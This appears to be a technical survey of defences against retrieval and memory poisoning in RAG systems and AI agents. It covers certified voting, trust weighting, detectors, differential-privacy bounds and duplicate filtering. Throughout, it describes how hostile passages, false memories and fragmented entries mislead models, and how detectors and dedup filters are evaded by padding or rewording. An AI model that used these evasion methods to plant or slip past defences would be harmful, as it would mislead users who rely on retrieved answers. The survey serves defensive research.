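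With eight honest passages and μ close to ½, the limits on the two error rates are about 6% and 14%. The contradiction model that Shen and colleagues used is 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately hard one. Those scores don't measure the error rates directly, but they give little reason to expect rates that low. The theorem also requires a "large enough" number of passages but gives no minimum, while the first limit tightens as passages are added, to about 0.6% with 80 honest passages. The theorem therefore gives no numerical certificate for the ten passages used in the main tests.

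In those tests, either the first or the last of the ten passages contained a planted instruction to give the attacker's answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and question set | Method | No attack | Hostile passage ranked first | Hostile passage ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, RealtimeQA | Ordinary RAG | 64 | 49 | 12 |
| | RobustRAG, keywords | 56 | 53 | 55 |
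| | ReliabilityRAG | 70 | 68 | 60 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | Ordinary RAG | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41 |
| | RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 66 | 59.6 | 65.4 |

ReliabilityRAG also scored 79 on biographies written by GPT-4o-mini when the last passage was hostile, compared with 61.4 for RobustRAG. Much of the gain probably comes from putting the selected passages in one prompt, which lets the model combine them freely. But this also removes the cap on each passage's influence. A passage that names Everest and adds a fraudulent link contradicts no other passage, so it can stay in the selected set, and nothing then limits its effect on the answer.

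For 50 passages, Shen and colleagues draw 20 random pairs, giving each rank 0.9 times the chance of the rank above it. They generate an answer from each pair and apply the same selection to the pairs. A hostile passage at rank 50 has about a 2% chance of appearing in any of the 20 pairs, while one at rank 1 appears in about four of them. On RealtimeQA with Mistral, accuracy was 72% both without an attack and with the hostile passage ranked last, but 54% with it ranked first. RobustRAG lost three points when the first passage was hostile, though it started lower, at 51%.

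*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) tested a reimplementation of ReliabilityRAG's contradiction check, using a small contradiction model and about five hostile passages among ten. The check let through 93.5% of the hostile passages and removed 45.8% of the genuine ones. This test falls outside ReliabilityRAG's guarantee, which requires an honest majority, but five planted passages per question is a common attack in this research.

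### Trust as an added score

Karunanidhi's study shows what happens when a system adds trust to a retrieval score. The system, an open-source memory for AI agents that Karunanidhi's company released, ranks entries mainly by

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust

An entry's trust score depends on how it arrived, and is 0 for untrusted sources such as web pages and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. An untrusted entry outranks a conversation if its lead in similarity exceeds 0.7 w_t/w_s, where w_t and w_s are the weights on trust and similarity. With the company's shipped weights, w_t = 0.15 and w_s = 0.60, that margin is 0.175. The false memories had a lead of 0.32 because they reused the wording of the questions.

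Karunanidhi planted three false memories for each of 120 questions, which together made up 1.2% of all entries. Accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300 without trust scores and to 0.317 with the shipped weights, and the difference between those two results was not significant. Raising w_t to 0.35 and lowering w_s to 0.45 widened the margin to 0.544 and improved accuracy to 0.475.

In that test, however, every untrusted entry was false. Two further tests separated the label from the falsehood.

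| Untrusted entries | Accuracy without trust scores | Accuracy with w_t = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| False memories only | 0.300 | 0.475 |
| False memories and many harmless, irrelevant entries | 0.317 | 0.700 |
| The genuine evidence, with no false memories | 0.858 | 0.042 |

The gain in the second row came partly from removing irrelevant entries along with the false ones. In the third row, no genuine evidence reached the prompt for any of the 120 questions. An untrusted entry needs a similarity above 1.04 to outrank a trusted entry at 0.5, and cosine similarity can't exceed 1. The defence replaced false answers mostly with refusals rather than other errors.

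Karunanidhi concludes that no weight works, since any weight that could stop this attacker would also shut out honest untrusted entries. This conclusion rests on the formula, as the study tested only two settings. A ratio w_t/w_s slightly above 0.46 would have offset the lead of 0.32 and might have let some genuine evidence through. But an attacker who optimised the wording could gain a larger lead, so a weight tuned to one attack wouldn't stop the next one.

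A confident false statement can earn a high trust score when the score is estimated from the text itself. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) uses the lower of the content score and the source score, so good writing can't give an entry a higher score than its source. If a system then adds this score to a similarity score, a close match to the question can still outweigh low trust.

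### A quota on untrusted content

Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many of the retrieved places untrusted entries can fill. An attacker then can't exceed the limit by making entries more similar to the query, and some honest untrusted evidence can still be retrieved. Karunanidhi didn't build or test such a limit in the study.

Its figures show that the quota would have to be below three to have any effect. The system retrieved 15 entries per question, and three of them (20%) were the false memories. A quota of one would still have admitted one false memory, probably the one most similar to the question, and would have kept out any genuine untrusted evidence that ranked below it.

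A quota on untrusted sources would give a certificate the bound it needs on h, the number of hostile inputs. If untrusted sources can fill at most two of eight places and the trusted sources are honest, then h is at most 2, and the summed-probability vote in the mountain example would hold. The quota would help much less in a shared prompt, where one passage can be enough to change the answer. The quota also depends on correct labels, so it needs something like Louck's record of origins to prevent laundering.

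### Detectors that rank well and still fail

An operator might instead justify a small h by filtering out hostile passages before the model reads them. Many such filters give each passage a suspicion score and remove those above a threshold. Researchers often report AUROC, the probability that a random hostile passage scores higher than a random genuine one. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can stay high even when the deployed filter stops working.

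Kumar and Sahaym trained a detector that caught every planted passage in a medical collection, but the planted passages were shorter than the genuine ones, and the detector had learned to flag short texts. When Kumar and Sahaym padded the planted passages to normal length with shuffled words, AUROC was still 0.953, but the detector missed 98.6% of them at its deployed threshold. If an attacker plants five such passages, about 4.9 get past the detector on average, more than the summed-probability vote in the mountain example can withstand.

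Another shortcut comes from how researchers build their attacks. The code for PoisonedRAG, a widely used attack, puts the target question at the start of every planted passage. Deleting that question raised the miss rate of Kumar and Sahaym's reimplementation of RAGuard, a published filter, from 19.1% to 76.3%. Here the ranking got worse too, with AUROC falling from 0.953 to 0.758. Of 21 published evaluations of defences, at least eight used passages that contained the question, and 12 didn't report how many genuine passages the filter removed at its deployed threshold.

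Each test result is based on only 40 questions, and the detector that failed worst was Kumar and Sahaym's own. Moving its threshold recovered part of the loss. When they allowed it to remove 5% of genuine passages, it missed 32.1% of the padded ones, or about 1.6 out of five. An operator could set such a threshold from the scores of genuine passages, without any examples of the attack.

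## From one token to a whole answer

The norm budget limits how much one passage can affect one token. With C = 1 and eight places for passages, filling an empty place changes the gap between two tokens' logits by at most 0.25, so no token becomes more than 1.28 times as likely. But the passage can have this much effect at every token of the answer, and any word it changes becomes part of the model's input for every later token.

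The cap holds at each step whatever the answer so far contains, so it also limits the whole answer. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. If a passage can change each token's probability by a factor of up to e^0.25, it can change the probability of a 200-token answer by a factor of up to e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹, which is so large that the limit rules out almost nothing.

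### Differential privacy and composition

Differential privacy provides a more careful way to add up these effects. A randomised algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set S of outputs,

Pr[output in S, with the record] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output in S, without it] + δ

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. As *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) puts it, e^ε bounds the multiplicative increase in an event's probability and δ the additive increase. In RAG, the record is a passage and the output is the whole answer. S can be any set, including the set of harmful answers, so the definition also limits manipulation. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) uses this to prove a limit on what an attacker can achieve by changing a few training examples.

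Composition rules combine the per-token bounds into a bound for the whole answer. The simplest rule adds the ε values, which gives 200 × 0.25 = 50 here. This total is pessimistic because it assumes that the passage raises the probability of every chosen token by as much as the cap allows. In a typical answer, the passage raises the probability of some chosen tokens and lowers that of others, so the log-ratios partly cancel.

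Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) takes account of this cancellation. It uses the Rényi divergence,

D_α(P ‖ Q) = ln(E_Q[(P/Q)^α]) / (α − 1)

which approaches KL divergence as α falls to 1 and the largest log-ratio as α grows without limit. An algorithm satisfies ρ-zCDP if this divergence is at most ρα for every α above 1. The ρ values of successive tokens add up, even though each token depends on the earlier ones.

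Vinod and colleagues prove that InvisibleInk's clipping costs C²/(2n²) per token at a temperature of 1, so an answer of up to T tokens satisfies zCDP with

ρ = TC²/(2n²)

For C = 1, n = 8 and T = 200, each token adds 1/128 to ρ, for a total of about 1.56. The log-ratio for the whole answer is then roughly normally distributed with mean 1.56 and standard deviation 1.77, so it is typically far below 50.

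A standard formula converts ρ into ε for any chosen δ:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

At δ = 10⁻⁶, this gives an ε of 10.9. Vinod and colleagues also state a tighter conversion, which gives about 10.1. Since ρ grows with T and with the square of C, an answer four times as long needs half the C to keep the same guarantee.

### How far a harmful answer's probability can rise

Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 100,000 without the hostile passage. With an ε of 10.9, its probability could rise to e^10.9 × 0.00001, or about 52%. The tighter conversion lowers this limit to about 24%.

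Most of what remains is also slack from the conversion. The zCDP definition can bound the event directly. If the event has probability a without the passage and q with it, then q^α × a^(1−α) ≤ e^(α(α−1)ρ) for every α above 1. Choosing the α that gives the lowest limit yields

q ≤ exp(−(√ln(1/a) − √ρ)²)

whenever ρ is below ln(1/a). For a = 1 in 100,000 and ρ = 1.56, the limit is 1.0%.

These figures apply when the hostile passage fills an empty place. If it replaces an honest passage, each logit can move twice as far, which multiplies ρ by four, to 6.25. The direct limit is then 45%, and the limit from ε and δ exceeds 100%.

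The kind of harmful answer determines what an attacker can achieve within the clipping rule. The first three rows of this table assume that the hostile passage uses its full allowance at every relevant token. The last column also assumes that the passage it displaced was using its full allowance in the opposite direction.

| Harmful answer, about 1 in 100,000 without the passage | Fills an empty place | Displaces an honest passage |
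|---|---|---|
| Depends on one rare token, such as the start of a fraudulent link | 1.3 in 100,000 | 1.6 in 100,000 |
| One exact text of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 94% | 12 in 100,000 | 86 in 100,000 |
| At least 130 of 200 evenly balanced word choices go the attacker's way | 0.7% | 23% |
| Limit computed directly from ρ | 1.0% | 45% |
| Limit computed from ε = 10.9 or 24.8 | 52% | none |

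The 52% therefore comes from the accounting, and no passage could reach it under this clipping rule. The direct limit is much closer to what is possible, but only for the third kind of harm, such as a long product review whose wording leans slightly towards one brand throughout. A real passage would probably be less effective than the table's attacker, because its author has to write one fixed text that pushes hundreds of word choices in the right direction.

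### What the guarantee is worth

An ε of about 10 is a weak formal privacy guarantee. Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, a survey of privacy accounting in RAG, calculates that it permits an attack that can tell whether a document is in the collection with an AUROC of 0.99995, where 0.5 is guessing. Attacks measured on two systems at ε = 10 reached only 0.45 to 0.53, compared with 0.61 to 0.66 on the same systems without protection. Zhang treats these results as evidence only about those systems and that data, since the guarantee allows much stronger attacks. The only justification Zhang found in the surveyed papers for choosing 10 is that the methods start to be useful there.

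Guaranteeing a correct answer requires more than guaranteeing privacy does. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) turns the privacy inequality into a certificate for a classifier. The probability of each class can change by at most a factor of e^ε in either direction, plus a term for δ, so the top class cannot change if its lead is large enough. At an ε of 10.9, even ignoring δ, the top answer would have to be almost three billion times as likely as the runner-up for this guarantee to hold.

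The direct limit does better. If wrong answers have a combined probability of 1%, a hostile passage in an empty place can raise it to at most 45%, so the right answer stays more likely than not. If the passage displaces an honest one, there is no useful limit. Lowering C to 0.25 would restrict the increase to about 10% even in that case, but all eight passages together could then change the odds between two tokens by a factor of only 1.65, so retrieval would have little effect.

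### Paying only for the tokens that need retrieval

Much of an answer doesn't depend on the retrieved passages, so a system can reserve its privacy budget for the tokens that do. *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy* (Koga, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from DPVoteRAG, a method that doesn't do this. DPVoteRAG divides the retrieved documents among m groups, has the model choose a next token using each group, adds random noise to the vote counts and outputs the token with the highest noisy count. Every token uses the same amount of ε. When Koga and colleagues asked what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is, the method produced "The Great Gatsby is a" and ran out of budget before "novel".

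Their second method, DPSparseVoteRAG, charges only when the groups disagree with the model's own guess:

1. Retrieve the documents, shuffle them and deal them into m groups. The tests used 30 to 50 groups of one document.
2. At each token, run the model once per group and once without documents.
3. Count the groups that chose the same token as the run without documents. Add noise to this count and compare it with a noisy threshold of about half the groups.
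4. If the count is above the threshold, output the no-retrieval token and charge nothing.
5. Otherwise, hold a noisy vote, output the winner, charge the budget once, and draw new noise for the threshold.
6. Stop at the end of the answer or when the budget is gone.

Steps 3 to 5 use the sparse vector technique, a method for asking many yes-or-no questions about private data. Its privacy loss depends on how many times the check fails, not how many times it succeeds. The shuffle in step 1 matters when groups hold several documents. If the system grouped them by search rank, one new document could push the others into different groups and change many votes.

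With the small model OPT 1.3B, DPSparseVoteRAG answered 48% of trivia questions correctly at a budget of ε = 5 per answer, compared with 40% for DPVoteRAG. The figures were 57% and 49% at ε = 10, and 61% and 51% at ε = 40. Koga and colleagues found that DPSparseVoteRAG mostly beat the model without retrieval at ε = 10 and above. They tested only questions with at least 20 relevant documents in Wikipedia, because a method that hides the effect of any one document can't use a fact that only one document contains.

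Grislain's DP-RAG adds clipped scores from each document to the log-probabilities of a public run, and it has no such check. Zhang writes DP-RAG's privacy loss as one term for retrieval plus one for every token, so the total still grows with the length of the answer.

*Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Flemings and colleagues, 2026) makes the privacy loss independent of the answer's length. Its method, DP-KSA, has the model answer separately from each of 80 documents and counts how many answers contain each word. One document can change any count by at most 1, and so the gap between two counts by at most 2. If the gap between the k-th and the next most common word is larger than 2, the top k words stay the same whichever document an attacker changes. DP-KSA picks k and tests the gap with added noise. If the test passes, it releases the k words, and the model writes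 the final answer from the question and those words alone, which adds no privacy loss however long the answer is. If the test fails, the model answers without retrieval.

The gains were small. With Llama 3.2 3B on Natural Questions, the F1 score (word overlap with the reference answer) was 21.7 without retrieval, 22.6 at ε = 2 and 25.2 at ε = 8. At ε = 1, the method did about as well as no retrieval or worse. DP-KSA resembles RobustRAG's keyword version, but because it has 80 answers, it can use a stricter test than a system with eight.

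### Many questions

Under the simple rule of adding the ε values, a hundred answers with an ε of 10 each have a total ε of 1,000. Zhang calculates that even the best possible general-purpose rule improves on this by less than 0.001 when each answer has an ε of 5 to 10.

*Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assigns the privacy budget to documents instead of questions. Its method, MURAG, gives each document enough budget for M questions. For every question, the system considers only documents that have budget left and whose relevance score exceeds a fixed threshold. It deducts one question's worth of budget from each of them, answers from the most relevant, and removes any document whose budget has run out. The total ε is M times the ε of one answer, however many questions people ask.

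With M = 1, MURAG beat the model without retrieval in most tests at a total ε of 10 over 100 questions, while counting each answer's privacy loss separately required an ε above 1,000 to reach similar accuracy. Those questions mostly needed different documents. For 400 related questions, only 17.6% of the documents that passed the threshold were among the 50 most relevant. A variant, MURAG-ADA, uses part of the privacy budget to choose a threshold for each question, which raised the share to 40.7%.

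The drawback is that documents get retired. Zhang calculates that if one question in four needs a certain document, that document has an even chance of being retired after fewer than three questions.

SparsePay-RAG, from *Only Pay What You Must Spend* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026), combines several of these ways to use less of the privacy budget. At each token, it runs the model without any documents and reads the model's prediction at successive internal layers. If the probability of a token rises steadily through the later layers and ends high, the system outputs that token without using any of the budget. Otherwise, it averages clipped differences from the no-retrieval run, as InvisibleInk does. It also sorts the documents into topic clusters and limits each cluster to five questions.

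Sun and colleagues tested all the methods on 100 Natural Questions with a total ε of 10 for the whole set.

| Method | OPT 1.3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 31% | 79% |
| DPSparseVoteRAG | 5% | 12% |
| MURAG | 39% | 78% |
| SparsePay-RAG | 51% | 85% |
| Ordinary RAG, no privacy | 60% | 85% |

DPSparseVoteRAG did so badly because its budget now had to cover a hundred answers. For the larger model, retrieval adds only six points in the first place, which is within the noise of a 100-question test.

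When limits apply to each query separately, a hostile document can shift the output again in every search that retrieves it. MURAG addresses this by giving each document one budget that covers its effect on all answers together. However, anyone who can ask questions can use up the budgets of honest documents. Wu and colleagues note that if a user repeats a question, only the first answer may be good. They suggest feeding earlier answers back in as documents, which can be done without further privacy loss. But if a hostile document had shaped an earlier answer, this would carry its effect into later ones.

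### Certifying a whole answer without noise

A system that needs only stable answers can avoid this accounting by always picking the top token. If the first token's lead is too large for h hostile passages to overturn, that token is the same with or without them, so the runs for the second token start from the same text. If the second token's lead is also large enough, so do the runs for the third, and so on. The caps therefore don't accumulate across tokens, and the whole answer tolerates as many hostile passages as its weakest token does.

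For clipped logits with C = 1 and eight passages, replacing one passage cannot change the answer if the top token leads by more than 0.5 logits at every step. If each token independently passes this test 99% of the time, only 13% of 200-token answers pass throughout. After the first failure, the guarantee ends unless the procedure follows every continuation the attacker could cause, as RobustRAG's certificate does.

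Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, develop this reasoning for a different attack, in which someone corrupts training data. They split the data into S groups, train one model on each and have the models vote on each token. A corrupted example can change only its own group's model, much as a hostile passage can change only its own run. If the top token leads by at least 2k + 1 votes, k corrupted examples can't change it.

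Stability means that no token changes, while validity means that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Targeted Partition Aggregation computes how many votes an attacker must change for validity to fail. It takes votes from whichever token is leading and gives them to the attacker's token until that token wins. In the mountain example, suppose four passages vote for Everest, three for K2 and one for Fuji. One hostile replacement can make K2 win, so the answer isn't stable. One replacement can't make Fuji win, because Fuji would have two votes and another mountain would have at least three.

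This calculation applies directly to retrieved passages, and it suits an operator who is more worried about one specific falsehood than about any change in the output. For a harmful phrase of several tokens, Ghitu and Wicker use the number of corrupted examples needed to win the easiest token. This number is safe but understates the protection, because an attacker has to win every token of the phrase. With retrieved passages, the hardest token is usually the name, since the honest runs help complete the sentence after it.

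Their phrase-level certificate has each model write several tokens on its own, then counts votes for whole phrases. This would help with retrieval too, since a hostile passage could no longer influence the honest runs through a shared partial answer. It also avoids voting after every token. However, the honest votes may split between different wordings of the same answer, as they did in Sharma's tests of voting by exact text.

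The multi-turn certificate transfers less well to retrieval. It assumes that an attacker has to corrupt several answers with one fixed set of poisoned examples, which weakens the attack on each answer. But retrieval systems fetch different passages for different questions, and an attacker can plant a separate document for each. The argument would apply to an agent that answers every question from the same few memory entries, if a single false answer did no harm. The printed theorem also seems to contain a mistake. The optimisation finds the largest share of prompts that the attacker can win, but the theorem presents it as the share that stays safe.

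The guarantees were strong for short outputs in the tests. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of software agents calling tools into 500 groups. For the median request, an attacker would have had to corrupt 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to force a different valid tool call. The combined models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model, but they took 150 seconds per response on one GPU instead of 0.3 seconds.

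Free text was harder. With OLMo 1B and 20 groups of human preference data, ordinary voting kept an average of 6.1 tokens stable against one corrupted example and 0.5 tokens against nine. Validity held for longer, at 20.8 and 9.2 tokens. A vote among eight passages would have an even smaller margin, since it can never tolerate more than three hostile ones.

Real attacks did much less damage than the certificates allow. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, which was enough to reach all 20 groups, so no certificate held. The most successful attack on OLMo 1B still worked only 5.7% of the time against the vote, compared with 48.9% against a single model.

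## Correlated and coordinated inputs

The caps described so far limit each passage, but one author can write several. With C = 1 in the mountain example, a hostile passage in an empty place can change the odds between two tokens by at most a factor of 1.28. Four such passages can change them by up to a factor of 2.7, or 7.4 if they displace honest passages. Sharma's bound for random draws from an agent's memory also loosens quickly as an attacker adds entries.

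### What a group of passages costs

At each token the cap grows in proportion to h, but over a whole answer the privacy cost grows with h². Together, h passages can shift each logit by hC/n, and ρ depends on the square of that shift:

ρ = T(hC/n)²/2 = h² × TC²/(2n²)

For a 200-token answer, ρ is 1.56 for one hostile passage in an empty place and 25 for four. Privacy researchers call a guarantee that covers several records at once group privacy. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, prove that any algorithm with parameter ρ for one record has a parameter of at most k²ρ for k records. They also show that no smaller bound holds in general, because adding normally distributed noise reaches this one exactly.

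The last column of this table applies the direct limit from the previous section to a harmful answer whose probability is 1 in 100,000 without the hostile passages.

| Hostile passages in empty places | Largest change in odds at one token | ρ over 200 tokens | Limit on the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 times | 1.56 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.65 times | 6.25 | 45% |
| 3 | 2.12 times | 14.1 | none |
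| 4 | 2.72 times | 25 | none |

"None" means that the accounting no longer rules anything out, which doesn't show that three passages could force the answer. If the hostile passages displace honest ones, two of them already bring ρ to 25.

Limits on the combined effect of all passages apply no matter how many of the passages share an author. Clipping keeps every logit within C of its no-retrieval value even if one person wrote all eight passages, and the budget in Anchored Decoding covers everything in the prompt. An operator who can't tell which passages share an author can rely only on these looser limits.

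Coordination also distorts the usual measurement of influence, which removes one passage at a time. When Dahal and Xiong planted five false passages and the attack worked, one of the five was almost always enough to reproduce the result. Removing any one of them would probably have changed little, so each would have looked harmless even though the five together determined the answer.

### When honest passages repeat each other

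Voting also becomes less reliable when honest passages share a mistake. Suppose each web page has a 10% chance of naming the wrong mountain. If eight pages err independently, the chance that five or more are wrong is about 0.04%. If all eight copy the same news agency report, the chance is 10%. It is still 10% if only five copy the report, because those five form a majority.

The effective number of independent inputs expresses this loss. Let r be the correlation between any two passages' errors. The average of n votes then has a variance 1 + (n − 1)r times as large as the average of n independent votes. Setting this equal to the variance for a smaller number of independent votes gives

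n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.3, eight passages are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and with r = 0.5, to 1.8. Adding passages doesn't help much, since n_eff can't exceed 1/r, which is 3.3 when r is 0.3. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives the same formula for language models that vote on an answer. The formula is exact if every pair of votes has the same correlation and an approximation otherwise. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses a panel of 21 model configurations to judge product labels, measured an average error correlation of 0.36, making the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges.

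The formula describes how much an average varies, so its result can differ somewhat from the weight a group of agreeing reports deserves. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates the exact weight in an artificial setting where each report is right 65% of the time and each source issues three reports. The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth.

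| Correlation between one source's reports | Formula | Exact weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Reading passages separately doesn't make the votes independent either, because the same model reads all of them. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026), a language model repeatedly extracted information from the same synthetic documents, and its errors had a correlation of 0.72 across attempts. A method that treated such reports as independent became badly overconfident. The method's ranges contained the true value 94.0% of the time with one report, but only 26.3% with 32 reports from one document. The gap closed when the reports came from more documents.

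RobustRAG's certificate doesn't assume independent inputs, so it remains valid when they are correlated, but correlation changes what an operator has to count. If a false press release reaches a news agency and five honest sites reprint it, h is 5 even though the attacker never touched those sites. That is more than the three that the summed-probability vote in the mountain example can withstand.

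### How common copies are, and how models treat them

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text. They linked 18.9% to an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the articles were only about 28% of the collection, so many copies' partners were missing. Of 150 linked pairs they sampled, 123 reflected real copying, according to labels that an AI assistant drafted and two of the researchers partly checked. Most of these were news agency stories (52) or articles shared between newspapers with the same owner (40). Every pair came from two different outlets, so a system that counted websites would have treated the two copies as separate confirmations.

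Metales and colleagues asked four models whether 80 false claims about invented people were true, showing them either one report or three identical reprints from invented outlets. Phi4 accepted 21% of the claims with one report and 90% with three reprints, and Llama 3.2 3B rose from 6% to 71%. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% with one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 64% to 76%, a difference that could be due to chance. With ten copies, phi4's acceptance rate fell back to 50%.

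A note that all the reports were reprints of one story made Gemini 2.5 Pro reject every claim or decline to give a verdict, but barely affected phi4 and Llama. Newer models may follow such notes more reliably, but a model can recognise that reports share an origin and still count them separately. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes this failure in medicine, where models treated a second report from the same clinical trial as independent support.

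Rewording can make repetition more convincing. In tests reported in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), models preferred several paraphrases of one source to distinct independent evidence when nothing in the prompt disagreed. Explicit contradictions made them more resistant to the repetition.

### The attacker helps to choose what the system retrieves

The share of hostile documents in the collection is an unreliable basis for estimating h, because a retriever selects for relevance and an attacker can write documents to be relevant to one question. If ten documents in a collection of 100,000 are hostile, a random selection of ten would contain 0.001 hostile documents on average, but the retriever's selection for that question could contain many more.

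*Coverage Is Not Containment* tested a system that retrieved ten documents per question from a collection of 100,000. The system screened uploads by checking each document against 5,570 sample questions and rejecting any that would rank highly for too many of them. This stops a document written to appear in every search, but the planted documents passed because each was relevant to only one topic. The number of places they filled in the results rose in step with the number planted, and ten planted documents filled 9.96 of the ten places on average.

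In a full test with Qwen2.5 7B, the model repeated the planted claim for 88% of the target questions, and never did so without the planted documents. The claim was a made-up code, and no honest passages in the prompt contradicted it. The test shows that the model repeats a claim when all its passages state it, but doesn't measure how often it follows false passages over true ones. The first result matters more for the caps, because no vote among the ten passages can recover the right answer when all of them are hostile.

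Checking each batch of uploads as a group worked against a crude version of the attack, in which the documents were nearly identical. When the documents varied more, an average of 4.5 hostile documents per question passed all the checks and reached the top ten. On a second collection, drawn from the general web, the average was 7.8. With ten passages and the honest leads from the mountain example, the summed-probability vote withstands four hostile passages.

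The paper also proves a limit for any check that uses only the uploaded documents and a fixed set of sample questions. The check's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between hostile and legitimate batches, so it can do little better than guess when the two kinds of batch look alike. The strongest classifier tested caught 4.2% of attacks while flagging 1% of legitimate uploads.

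This result depends on which legitimate uploads the classifier must avoid flagging. The classifier separated the attacks perfectly from ordinary uploads on a topic, but failed when the comparison included batches that the researchers had moved to the same thinly covered regions of the embedding space as the attacks. Real users may upload such niche material, but the paper doesn't measure how often they do.

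A check made at retrieval time can also use information about which questions people ask. The paper's detector flags clusters of recent documents that are retrieved for the target question but for hardly any others. It caught all 300 attacks with a 1% false-alarm rate. The researchers acknowledge that it would be weaker for popular questions, against slow campaigns, and against an attacker who generates searches to make a topic look popular.

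*Through the Stealth Lens* calls attacks that need a majority of the retrieved passages impractical because the attacker would have to plant and maintain so many. The results above weaken that argument for open collections, since about ten short documents were enough, regardless of the collection's size. The argument is stronger where each author's identity is checked or where a search engine makes high ranks hard to get, but the test included neither condition.

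### What additional hostile documents achieve

The first hostile document in a shared prompt can account for most of an attack's effect. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack in which the attacker rewrites a genuine document around a false claim without knowing what users will ask. The tests below used biomedical questions, a retriever that returned five documents, and GPT-4o mini to write the answers. Another language model judged whether each answer adopted the false claim.

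Among questions for which the system retrieved hostile text, the attack succeeded 78.3% of the time with one planted document and 90.2% with five. With one document, the system retrieved hostile text for 75.7% of questions, so the attack succeeded on about 59% of all questions. In a harder version, where one document had to mislead users about many different facts, the rate rose from 46.8% to 53.9%.

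Chen and colleagues also varied the number of correct documents. With one hostile document and five correct ones in the collection, the attack still succeeded 63.0% of the time. At most four correct documents could fit in the model's input alongside the hostile one. Giving each passage one vote would usually have favoured the correct documents, so a cap on each passage's influence helps most in this case.

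Malicious passages don't always displace legitimate ones. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) studies a system that answers from text passages and a network of facts extracted from them. The documents were UK building regulations, and the attacker tried to change the required value in 150 provisions. An attack was counted as successful only if the answer left out the correct value, gave the attacker's value and wasn't a refusal.

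| Planted passages per question | References per answer | Hostile share of references | Attack succeeded | Correct value missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 4.5 | 22% | 13.3% | 37% |
| 5 | about 12 | 42% | 24.2% | 61% |

Even with only one hostile passage, the system cited it in every answer, so better retrieval can't explain the rise. The number of genuine references also grew, from about 3.5 to 7 per answer. The hostile passages appeared alongside the correct evidence and made up a larger share of the evidence overall.

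A hostile share of 42% is below the 46% that a summed-probability vote would tolerate if every honest passage favoured the right value by 0.85. But many of the seven genuine references probably discuss other provisions and would give the right value no support, which lowers the share the vote can tolerate.

### Fragments that mislead only together

Hostile entries can work together without repeating the same claim. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,227 test cases for agents with long-term memory. The attacker plants one false entry in some cases and spreads the message over several entries in others. Each of those several entries is plausible by itself, and the agent reaches the harmful conclusion only when it reads them together.

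Averaged over ten models with no defence, the single entries corrupted the agent's behaviour in 45.4% of cases and the fragments in 51.7%. A consistency check on each new entry reduced these rates to 4.8% for the single entries but only 22.5% for the fragments. The fragments' main weakness was that the agent had to retrieve all of them. When it did, they caused the harmful response in 83.6% of cases.

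By contrast, giving less weight to unreliable sources during retrieval worked better against fragment attacks than against single-entry attacks. It reduced the success rate of fragment attacks to 17.0%, but that of single-entry attacks only to 43.7%, probably because a fragment attack fails if even one fragment is missing.

Reading each entry in a separate run should also hinder attacks that split a message into fragments across entries, since no run would contain the whole message. The fragments could still combine through the partly written answer that all the runs share. For the same reason that they hinder these attacks, separate runs answer honest questions badly when those questions need several passages. None of the twelve defences that Gao and colleagues tested reads entries separately, so the effect is unmeasured.

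### Removing duplicates

The simplest remedy for repetition is to keep one copy of each text. This approach assumes that copies look alike and that texts that look alike are copies. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, tested the first assumption with groups of six false passages, either nearly identical or reworded to share few words. They used filters that compared either the words in two passages or their embeddings.

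| Filter and threshold | Near-identical groups caught | Reworded groups caught | Genuine same-topic pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words, 0.60 | 100% | 0% | not reported |
| Embedding similarity, 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Embedding similarity, 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Embedding similarity, 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The 0.95 threshold looks usable. But Lee and Kim required the reworded passages to differ in wording and did not limit how similar their embeddings could be, so an attacker who knew about the embedding filter might evade it more often.

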